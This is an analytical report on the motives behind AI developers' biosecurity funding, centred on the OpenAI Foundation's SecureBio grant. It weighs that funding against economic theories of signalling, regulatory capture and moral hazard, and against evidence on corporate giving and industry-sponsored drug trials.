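# Why AI Developers Fund Biosecurity: Influence, Reputation or Unmet Need

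## Who pays for biological risk work and why the motive is disputed

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous pathogens from causing mass harm, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or someone who built them on purpose. Governments and a few large charities have paid for most of it. AI developers (companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general AI models) now pay for some of it too, as do charities whose wealth comes from those companies. Developers are unusual donors because their own products may make biological attacks easier and legislators are still deciding what to demand of them. Some observers therefore think developers fund biosecurity to influence regulation, determine how testers examine their models, or look responsible (the positioning explanation). Others think the money goes to useful work that no other funder would cover (the gap-filling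 explanation).

A grant from August 2026 fits both accounts. The OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for engineered pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, to speed up that search. Another SecureBio team tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological danger. SecureBio said the money may be spent only on detection and does not limit what anyone in the organisation can research, publish or say. A critic can still accurately say that OpenAI's charity is funding an organisation that tests OpenAI's models, and a supporter can just as accurately say that the grant gives an early-warning system money it lacked.

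### What the money buys

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the Foundation's programme on "AI resilience", its term for society's defences against harm from AI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a field that runs from before an attack to well after it. Prevention means keeping expertise, equipment and materials away from people who would misuse them. It includes synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers check what customers order and who the customers are. Detection means noticing an outbreak early. Protection includes masks and systems that clean indoor air, while treatment covers vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures.

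Detection is one example of how technical this work is. A conventional test looks for pathogens on a list, so it could miss one that an attacker engineered to match nothing on that list. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without choosing targets in advance. It takes SecureBio fourteen days to get from collecting a sample to a usable result, and the grant is meant to cut that to three. If infections doubled every four days, a hypothetical rate, getting results eleven days sooner would mean catching an outbreak at about a seventh of the size.

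Biological risk concerns AI developers because their models can do biology. A general model trained on scientific text can explain a laboratory protocol or suggest why an experiment failed, and without safeguards it will do so for an attacker as readily as for a vaccine researcher. SecureBio reports that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested, each in the expert's own area. Zaremba worries that such help lowers the barrier for malicious people. A specialist quoted in Scientific American worried more that it would make sophisticated groups with good facilities even more capable.

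A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which in this field usually means whether it could help someone cause biological harm. The cheapest version is a written exam. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources such as web search, and it is harder to measure. Researchers can split volunteers into two groups, set both the same task and let only one group use the model. If 10 of 50 people succeeded with web search and 15 of 50 succeeded with the model, the uplift would be ten percentage points. A model can score very well on the exam and give no uplift, because people could have found the answers online or because the hard part was handling cells and glassware. Researchers don't yet know how closely exam scores track practical ability in the lab. The Hewlett Foundation, an older charity outside the AI industry, is paying Stephen Turner and colleagues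 to study this, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

These measurements matter commercially because developers use them to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access checks that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, has a "critical" level for biology and chemistry. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the company is supposed to stop further development of a model that reaches this level. A result just under a threshold can therefore spare a developer a delay or an expensive set of safeguards. Whoever designs the test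 or sets the threshold influences that result.

### Ways of paying

Cash grants are the easiest form of funding to trace. Scientific American reported that OpenAI the company committed $1 million in total to a round of grants whose recipients included the security nonprofit NTI. This was in addition to the Foundation's giving.

In-kind spending means giving model credits, computing power, access or staff time instead of cash, and the headline sums can be large. When Britain put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million, all of it in credits and model access, as Stan reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The £200 million is a maximum, and it overstates the companies' contribution relative to the government's, because a credit costs the developer only the computing needed to honour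 it, whatever its list price, and the laboratory can spend it only on the developer's products. Sometimes the developer mainly gives permission to use a model. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI opened its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence.

In a commissioned test, the developer pays an outside organisation to evaluate a model. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for examining GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. This creates a closer financial tie than a grant to a detection laboratory, because the money goes to the people evaluating the developer's model. The developer usually also decides who may test the model, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on.

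OpenAI has also bought shares in biosecurity companies. It led a $15 million funding round in Red Queen Bio, a startup working on defences against AI-enabled bioweapons, a month after it backed the biosecurity software company Valthos, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI contributed only part of the $15 million. Investors also hope to make a profit, so counting such sums as gifts would overstate how much a developer has given away, though having shareholders may not make a startup's defences any less effective.

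The rest of the money stays inside the company and pays for staff who test models for dangerous abilities, build filters, or study how attackers might get around them. Outsiders can rarely tell how much the company spends on this research, because the same engineers and tests also support the product.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the company

Much of the argument about developer money concerns one charity, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring completed on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant,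 a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. Its tax filing for the end of 2025 listed $140.2 billion in equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to New York Times figures cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

On the day of the restructuring, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced a $25 billion commitment to two areas, health and AI resilience (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). Biosecurity is one part of the resilience work, so the $25 billion is a poor guide to what biosecurity will receive. OpenAI declined to give a timeline for spending it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Despite its name, the Foundation is a public charity, so it is not bound by the rule that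 makes most large foundations pay out 5 percent of their assets each year.

The Foundation, a charity, formally controls the company because it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. When SecureBio announced its grant, Zico Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, bringing the number to two of eleven, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must also give the Foundation the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable.

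Opinions differ on whether the OpenAI Foundation could ever act against the company. "They're never going to make a decision that is bad for the company," Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, said in Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026). "Never" looks too strong, since Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain counts this testimony in the committee's favour but notes that the public does not know when or why it made the requests. Christiano, who joined the same committee, has been critical too, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

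Still, the Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI. At the value in the tax filing, a 1 percent change in the company's worth changes the value of that stake by about $1.4 billion, roughly eighty times the SecureBio grant. A grants officer may never think about this, but the Foundation gains far more from the company's good reputation than it spends on any one detection project, and it does so without anyone giving instructions.

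### Four claims about the same money

People who argue about motive tend to run together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One charge is that the money shapes how the law defines biological risk. If legislators rely on experts funded by developers to understand the danger, the rules may require what developers already do and leave out what would cost them more. That would be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Not For Private Gain comes nearest to this charge when it warns that the Foundation must not become "just an ordinary PR or government affairs arm", though the coalition was discussing a programme for workers, not biosecurity. Its better evidence of influence does not involve grants. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, weaker than the first in the coalition's judgement, to comply with California's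 AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. SB 53 penalises the company for breaking that framework, so OpenAI partly wrote the rules it must follow.

A second claim is that whoever pays for tests early on can make their preferred evaluation method the norm across a field. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, listed support for independent testing and for "new and stronger industry standards" among the Foundation's plans for model safety, and clearly meant this as a public benefit. Critics of an earlier $2 million OpenAI programme for research on AI harms called it "grantwashing". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that they feared small grants would create conflicts of interest for researchers and forestall independent inquiry. Their fear reflects the funding effect, a statistical tendency for sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the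 sponsor.

Another suggested motive is reputation. In January 2026, Bracy told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", no matter how much it spent. She was judging the institution as a whole, two months before Taylor named biosecurity as an initial focus.

The claim that this money fills a gap comes mostly from people who give or receive it, which is a reason for caution but hardly refutes the claim. SecureBio said its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because of the cost of sequencing supplies. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), the Foundation's case for another programme, on open health data, makes the general argument that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for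 them. The same could be true of a warning system that protects everyone, whether or not they help pay for it.

All four claims about the SecureBio grant could be true at once. The laboratory could buy supplies and analyze more samples. OpenAI could mention the grant when a legislator asks what it is doing about biology. SecureBio could give officials more data to support its view of the danger, a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone notices, and so influence the laws they write. It could also become larger and better known, which would give its other team's methods for testing models more credibility.

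Motive, effect and additionality are best considered separately. Motive is why the Foundation's staff and directors approved the grant. Emails, minutes and testimony can provide evidence of this, though people often act for several reasons at once. Effect is what changed afterwards, whether in a sequencing laboratory, a statute or an evaluator's report. A donor can influence regulation without ever thinking about it, or try to and fail. A grant can also have effects that run against its purpose. Better outside defences might lead a developer, or those who press it, to accept weaker safeguards, which is called substitution.

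Additionality is the share of a funded activity that would not have happened without that funder. If other donors would have given SecureBio $12 million of the $17.2 million, the additional part would be $5.2 million, or about 30 percent. If they would instead have given all of it a year later, the Foundation bought a year of earlier warning, which could be worth a great deal or very little depending on what happens in that year.

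A developer's motive does not determine whether its money was needed. A developer that cares only about its image might fund a detection network that nobody else would, while a sincere one might pay for work that a government was about to cover. Proof that SecureBio had no other donor would therefore not rule out that OpenAI was seeking influence. The sequencing could also still be valuable if a leaked memo showed that OpenAI had funded it for its reputation. In OpenAI's case, the other possible funder may be the company itself. Not For Private Gain objects to the Foundation spending on things that the company could and would have paid for on its own. Such spending saves the shareholders money but adds nothing to the work, however good the project is.

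## What economic theory predicts about each motive

Economists have several models of why a company might have paid for a project anyway. They designed most of these models for ordinary markets and pollution, not pandemics, so the models' usefulness here depends on whether their assumptions hold for biological risk.

### Why a profit-seeking firm might protect everyone

The gap-filling explanation rests on the underfunding of public goods, which people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for others. An early warning of a new pathogen comes close to being one, since a city that paid nothing towards the sequencing can still act on the result. Suppose a warning system costs 60 and ten companies would each gain 30 from the lower risk. Together they would gain 300, five times the cost. Yet no company would spend 60 alone to gain 30, and each would rather wait for the others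 to pay. Nobody builds the system unless a government taxes everyone to pay for it or a donor steps in.

AI safety research has a similar weakness. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers probably spend too little on exploratory safety research because competitors benefit from findings they did not pay for. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, and found that the supplier may underinvest in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Tsoy did not model catastrophic risks, for which the shortfall should be larger, since most of the people a pandemic would kill are not the developer's customers and have no way to pay it to take precautions.

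Still, one company might have enough at stake to pay alone. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, victims could sue its developer, and governments might ban the technology regardless of whose model it was. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper about when competing AI firms would slow down without government intervention, models an extreme case in which a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In that case, a developer expecting $500 billion in future profits would have an expected gain of $50 million from cutting the chance of losing them by one in ten thousand. A grant the size of SecureBio's $17.2 million would pay for itself if it cut that chance by about one in 29,000, even if the developer cared nothing for its image or for anyone's welfare. Nobody can measure a change that small, though. Detection also limits an outbreak instead of preventing it,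 so a ban might follow anyway.

The American nuclear industry shows that companies will sometimes pay to protect one another. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Trout recounts, plant operators realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, and they built up an institute that inspects their plants. Trout thinks AI developers share a reputation in the same way, but also expects some to free-ride, because a careless developer keeps all its savings while its competitors share the damage. The nuclear operators, however, acted only after an accident, and they had the backing of a regulator that could revoke licences.

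Liability is a weaker incentive than it looks because a company can't pay out more than it has. Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion claim could bankrupt several AI startups, though not Google or Microsoft. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by that October, judging by the value of its Foundation's stake, but a severe pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage. Once a company is bankrupt, its shareholders lose no more money if more people die. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore proposes that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an unsafe system without independent certification, whether or not harm follows. Without such an arrangement, fear of lawsuits gives developers the least extra reason to prevent the largest disasters, which biosecurity funders worry about most.

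Staff may also support biosecurity funding because they want to prevent a pandemic. Letting them act on that can benefit their employer, for instance by making it easier to hire and keep people who care about the problem. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson modelled companies that capture part of the value created when socially responsible employees correct a social ill. In some settings, such a company does best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then profiting from acting responsibly under them. A company's grants team can therefore be sincere while its lobbyists make the problem worse.

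### What a gift reveals about the giver

Outsiders can't observe how much a developer cares about biological risk, and its test results are only partial evidence. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Outsiders might learn more from a gift, if an indifferent developer would not have made it.

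The classic account of this is *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which is about how employers can identify productive applicants before hiring them. In the example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and education doesn't change what either group can produce. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After paying for the education, a more productive worker would have 1.25 and a less productive one 0.5, compared with 1 for skipping it, so only the more productive workers get it. Employers are then right to believe that educated workers are more productive. This works only because education costs the more productive workers less.

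A grant can work in the same way. Suppose it costs 60 and a reputation for responsibility is worth 50. A worried developer also gains 30 from lower biological risk, so it gives, because its net cost of 30 is less than the reputation is worth. An indifferent developer gains nothing from lower risk, so it doesn't give, because the full 60 is more than the reputation is worth. Anyone who sees the grant can therefore correctly conclude that the giver is worried.

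If the grant instead consists of model credits that cost the developer a tenth of their face value, the indifferent developer pays 6 for a reputation worth 50, so it gives too. Because both developers give, observers learn nothing about either of them from the gift, although the recipient may do excellent work with it. Access to an existing model, which OpenAI offers to vetted biodefence developers, may raise the same problem.

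The practice can continue even after observers catch on, because giving has to bring only slightly more than 6 in reputation, and a developer that stopped might look worse than its competitors. Spence described stable outcomes of this kind, in which everyone gets the credential because employers would penalise those without it, so employers learn nothing from it.

Cash can also fail to distinguish the two developers. In the example, it works only if the reputation is worth between 30 and 60. If it were worth 100, the indifferent developer would pay too. For OpenAI, the reputation could easily be worth more than the SecureBio grant, which is tiny compared with the Foundation's stake in the company. The grant also came from the Foundation rather than the company, so it is poor evidence of what the company's other shareholders would give up for biosecurity. Delaying a profitable model because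 of a worrying biological test result would be much better evidence, because an indifferent company would lose a great deal by doing so.

Spence's job seekers enter the market rarely and have no reputation for honesty to protect, whereas the leading AI developers are few and will deal with the same regulators for years, so observers can compare their promises with what they later do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking not only at formal commitments but also at how organisations ordinarily behave and at steps such as allowing audits.

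The reputational reward can include praise from a respected organisation. NTI's *Risky Business* called OpenAI's approach to biosecurity "a commendable step forward", while adding that the real test would be how its protections performed. NTI had a grant from the round that OpenAI contributed to, but its praise was for refusals and monitoring, and it might have written the same without the grant.

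### Forestalling a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, proposed that companies restrain themselves so that political action is no longer worth the effort. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigners would have to spend 40 in time and money to get it passed. The net gain would be 60, so they campaign. If companies voluntarily take steps worth 65, the law would add only 35, which is less than the 40 needed to pass it, so they don't campaign. The companies avoid the stricter law, and the public ends up with 65 instead of 60, so forestalling a law can benefit the public too.

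For this to work, the threat of a law must be real and campaigning must be expensive. The voluntary steps must also achieve part of what the law would have achieved, and they must last. Developers may find it hardest to make them last, because they could drop a measure once the campaigning stops. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI systems in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Such self-regulation depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

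On this model, a detection grant is a poor way to forestall an AI law, because compulsory tests for dangerous models would be nearly as useful after a grant to SecureBio as before it. A developer trying to avoid such a law would do better to publish a safety framework and test its own models. Legislators don't weigh laws this precisely, though, and a generous company may get credit for being helpful in general. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. Joint pledges by developers may therefore do more to forestall laws than any single grant.

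If developers fund biosecurity to forestall a law, their spending should rise when legislation is close and fall when the threat of it passes. A rise alone is weak evidence of this motive, because a model that is newly good at biology would alarm legislators and sincere donors at the same time. A spending cut after a bill failed, while the developer's models were still improving, would be stronger evidence.

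### Raising rivals' costs and finding moral allies

A developer may sometimes want a law. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways of harming competitors. A company can sell at a loss until they go out of business, which is expensive and may never pay off. Or it can increase their costs, which lets it raise prices or take customers immediately, even if they survive. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the company that wants it almost nothing.

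The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the developer can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the developer's average cost. Suppose required safeguards cost a large developer $1 per customer and its smaller competitors $5. If the competitors cut back and the market price rises by $2, the large developer gains $1 per customer. If customers would rather go without than pay more, the price barely rises and the safeguards the developer lobbied for reduce its profit.

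Biological testing suits this strategy because so much of its cost is fixed. A laboratory trial with volunteers costs about the same for a model with a million users as for one with a hundred million. Mandatory monitoring would also burden some developers more than others. OpenAI already flags conversations about biology automatically, according to NTI, so a law requiring this would add little to its costs, but a developer that lets anyone download its model and run it privately could hardly comply. A developer pursuing this strategy would fund evaluators and standards bodies whose methods might become compulsory. It would have no reason to fund wastewater sequencing, which costs its competitors nothing. A rule that drives out competitors could still be worth having if it prevents a pandemic, a benefit not included in the company profits and consumer gains that Salop and Scheffman counted.

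A company that wants a law for commercial reasons does better with allies who want it for moral reasons. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the standard example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned on principle for laws that closed bars on Sundays, while bootleggers backed them because the laws shut down their legal competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle stressed that bootleggers care about a rule's details. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. Yandle's favourite case from the 1970s was an American law requiring new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it, as did producers of dirty coal, who would otherwise have lost customers.

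In AI policy, the Baptists would be biosecurity researchers who sincerely want rules on dangerous models. The bootlegger would be a developer that can meet those rules more cheaply than its competitors. A grant could make the researchers more prominent without changing their beliefs. To detect a bootlegger, one would look at the details of the rules it supports. Yandle listed exemptions for existing producers and requirements to use a particular technology as clues. The equivalents here would be an exemption for models already on sale, or a requirement to run a test the developer already uses. It would be hard to call a developer a bootlegger if it backed an equally protective rule under which it lost as much as its competitors.

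The theory is easy to overuse. Yandle remarked that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere" once someone has explained the idea. Almost every rule makes money for somebody, so finding a company that gains from a rule doesn't show that the company caused it.

Companies can also influence a law earlier, by shaping how legislators understand the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article on regulatory capture, argues that technology companies have strong incentives to frame problems so that the resulting rules suit them. It says AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and companies know far more than regulators. Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), a joint announcement with Google DeepMind, presents frontier AI models as necessary for responding to biological threats. That may well be right, but a company that develops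 such models would want legislators to believe it even if it were wrong.

### When outside defences weaken safeguards

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by monitoring their customers, charging the careless ones more and refusing some claims. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts more than make up for the lost care.

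The same argument applies to biosecurity as substitution, in which a developer weakens its safeguards because outside defences have improved. A detection laboratory can't correct this as an insurer might, because it has no say over what the developer's model refuses to do.

The expected harm from AI-assisted attacks is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Outside defences reduce the damage, and weaker safeguards raise the chance. Substitution therefore outweighs the direct benefit when

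(new chance ÷ old chance) > (old damage ÷ new damage).

If detection cuts the damage from an attack by a fifth, the world is worse off if the chance of an attack rises by more than a quarter. If detection halves the damage, the chance would have to more than double.

This leaves out natural outbreaks and attackers who don't use AI, which the same defences would make less harmful. Suppose expected damage is 100 from AI-assisted attacks and 200 from everything else, and detection cuts both by a fifth. Total damage falls from 300 to 240, of which 80 comes from AI-assisted attacks. The chance of those attacks would now have to rise by 75 percent to cancel the benefit. Substitution is thus a stronger objection to defences that work only against AI-assisted attacks than to general ones such as clean indoor air.

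The closest formal result is about regulation rather than grants. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it. A weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can backfire and reduce safety, while suitable standards for both improve it. Tsoy, who modelled competition and bargaining in more detail, did not find this effect. Whether pressure on one party makes another less careful seems to depend a good deal on the model's assumptions about the market.

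OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said biosecurity strategy had to shift from trying to block everything to resilience, according to a rough machine translation on the financial site Longport. If attackers will eventually get capable models from somebody, investing in resilience makes sense however strict OpenAI's own safeguards are. Critics might still take the shift for substitution, but to demonstrate it they would need to show that safeguards became weaker, or that someone stopped asking for stronger ones, because outside defences had improved. Better outside defences could even make developers more careful. For example, sequencing that helped investigators trace an engineered pathogen might make a careless developer easier to sue.

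### Observations that would separate the explanations

The facts that are easiest to collect often fit both self-interest and unmet need. Donors who want attention publicise their grants, but so do donors who hope others will contribute. Computing credits cost a developer little to give, yet they may be what a laboratory short of computing power needs. A grant without conditions also fits both motives, because the recipient's independence protects its research and makes its good opinion more valuable to the donor.

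A donor's response to unwelcome findings can help show whether it wants better information or a good reputation. If a funded evaluator reported that a model was more dangerous than its developer had said, a developer that wanted better information would keep funding the evaluator and act on the result. One that wanted a good reputation might also keep funding it, since dropping the evaluator would look bad. Continued funding is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than an expensive change to the model, while cutting off the evaluator without another good reason would be strong evidence of insincerity.

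| Observation | Points towards positioning | Points towards gap-filling | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or credits | Credits announced at list price when the recipient needs cash | Cash that costs more than the reputation it could buy | Credits for work that needs a lot of computing; cash grants that are tiny beside the developer's value |
| Timing | Spending falls after a bill fails, though the danger is growing | Spending follows the danger even when no law is in prospect | Spending rises as models improve and legislators take notice |
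| Strings attached | The donor can veto publication or choose the test | Conditions only prevent misuse of the money | No strings at all |
| Publicity | The donor spends heavily on promotion or times announcements for hearings | The donor gives quietly, or publishes details that help other funders | An ordinary press release |
| Choice of topic | Tests and standards that the donor already meets and competitors don't | Neglected work with no bearing on the donor's rules or sales | Evaluations that are both needed and likely to influence regulation |
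| Response to unwelcome findings | The donor ends funding or access, or suppresses the result | The donor publishes the result and accepts a costly delay or stronger safeguards | Funding continues but nothing else changes |

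## What studies of corporate giving in other industries found

It is rarely possible to tell from one grant why a company made it, but patterns can emerge across thousands. Economists have used tax records to check whether large American companies time their charitable gifts to suit their political needs. Medical researchers have compared the results of company-funded drug trials with those of other trials. The evidence of motive is more direct for tobacco companies, because litigation made their internal documents public.

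### Gifts that follow committee seats

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied 324 charitable foundations attached to big American companies, using tax returns from 1998 to 2014, which list each sizeable grant and its recipient. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year, split among about 125 recipients.

Political gifts are hard to tell from ordinary ones. A bank may fund charities in New York because its staff live there, and New York's representatives may want seats on the committee that oversees banks. The bank would then be giving in the districts of useful politicians without trying to influence anyone. Bertrand and colleagues addressed this by studying changes in committee seats. Companies must disclose which issues they lobby on, and each committee in Congress covers certain issues, so they could count how many of a company's issues each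 member of the House of Representatives dealt with. They then checked whether a company's foundation gave more to charities in a member's district after that member joined a committee that covered the company's issues. They compared the foundation with its own usual giving in that district, and allowed for anything that changed all companies' giving there at the time.

A 1 percent rise in the number of relevant issues was associated with a 0.04 percent rise in foundations' charitable giving to the district. Contributions from the companies' political action committees, which give money to election campaigns, rose by about 0.64 percent. If campaign contributions are entirely political, and politically motivated gifts to charity respond just as strongly to a committee seat, then the political share of charitable giving is 0.040 ÷ 0.637, or 6.3 percent. American companies gave about $18 billion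 to charity in 2014, so the political part would be $1.13 billion, nearly two and a half times what political action committees gave candidates that year.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the political share of charity runs from 2.7 to 10.4 percent, and a less strict comparison gave an estimate of 15.9 percent. The estimate also assumes that a committee seat raises the value of charitable giving and campaign contributions equally. If it raised the value of campaign contributions twice as much, the political share would be 12.6 percent. Other evidence in the paper doesn't need this assumption. For example, when a member left the House, foundations gave less in the district and then gradually gave more again. This is consistent with foundations having tried to win favor with an influential member who was then replaced by a newcomer.

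Even so, a 6.3 percent average is very weak evidence about any one grant. Gifts for education responded most to committee seats, while gifts to health charities showed no statistically significant response. Bertrand and colleagues think politicians benefit most from charities that appeal to their voters. Sequencing wastewater for unknown pathogens would win few votes, so this kind of influence poorly explains a grant like SecureBio's. A developer would gain more from funding an organisation whose expertise officials rely on.

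### From a grant to a regulator's reasoning

American federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before issuing a final version. Officials have good reason to discount a company's complaint about a rule that would cost it money, but they may treat the same complaint from a charity as independent confirmation. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether companies' grants to charities help produce such supporting comments.

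The researchers collected almost a million comments that organisations had posted on the government's website between 2003 and 2016. They used software to match the names on the comments to large companies and to the nonprofits listed in the tax returns of those companies' foundations. This left 892 companies, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented at least once and received a corporate grant.

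The researchers first looked at whether a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. Most possible pairs have nothing to do with each other, so only 0.175 percent did so in a given year. A pair was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, even when compared only with itself in other years. That amounts to about one extra case for every 750 pairs. The increase fell to 46 percent after the researchers allowed for how active each organisation was that year. In this strictest comparison, grants made the year after a comment showed no such link, which makes it less likely that donor and recipient merely had long-standing interests in common.

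The study then examined the content of the comments using latent semantic analysis. This method counts the words in each document, ignoring their order, and gives more weight to words that few documents contain. It then condenses the counts into a shorter list of numbers, so that documents with related vocabulary have similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, a smaller angle between two arrows means the documents are more similar.

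One pair of comments shows what the method detects. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to credit for poorer families and minorities. The next year both objected to a proposed mortgage rule, arguing that down payments would keep people from getting loans. Bertrand and colleagues don't allege deception, and Greenlining had obvious reasons of its own to worry about down payments.

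Across all the pairs that commented on the same rule, comments were more similar after a recent grant by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Comparing each pair only with itself gave 6.1 percent. Both differences are small, and the second is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Similar words can carry opposite messages, so the researchers also checked how negative each comment was. Grants made no measurable difference to how closely the two tones matched. Recipients were therefore unlikely to be borrowing their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, but the tone of the comments also gives no sign that grants brought the two sides' positions closer together.

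Finally, the authors examined the discussion of comments that an agency publishes with its final rule. They compared companies that had commented on the same rule. The agency's discussion was closer to a company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation, if a nonprofit the company had recently funded had also commented. Among agencies that usually name commenters, officials cited these companies about 33 percent more often. Controlling for what each company spent on lobbying the agency barely changed the results.

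This study is the closest test of the claim that developers' grants could shape how regulators see biological risk. For the claim to be true, money has to affect what outside experts tell officials, and officials have to take notice. Most lobbying happens in meetings and phone calls that leave no text to study, but the researchers could follow both steps in dated documents. They compared companies' comments with the agencies' discussion of a rule rather than with its legal text, which may change by only a single word. The results therefore show that officials paid these companies more attention, but don't establish that officials weakened any rules.

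The pattern could mean that nonprofits change what they say in return for money, or that companies find nonprofits that already agree with them and pay for the staff time it takes to comment. Even if no nonprofit changes its position, the funding can mislead an official who doesn't know about it. Suppose five charities sincerely support a rule and five oppose it, but none can afford to write a detailed comment. If a company funds the five opponents, the official hears only from them and concludes that independent experts are against the rule.

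Individual cases support both readings. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". Mobil's foundation seems to have preferred existing allies. Its 1994 budget listed what the company would get out of each grant. In the entry for a $12,500 grant to a Harvard centre for risk analysis, the foundation credited the centre with influencing clean air legislation and expected it to influence future environmental rules.

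### How honest studies can favour a sponsor

Developers also pay for tests of their own models. The best comparison is medicine, where companies routinely pay for trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

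The review reports its results as risk ratios, where 1 means that a finding was equally common in company-funded and independently funded studies. If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in every 100 company-funded ones did.

| Finding | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95 percent confidence interval | Papers |
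|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way, but TranspariMED (2017) said the review showed that company-funded studies routinely find fewer harms. The figures for effectiveness are more certain, though the reviewers rated that evidence as only moderate in quality.

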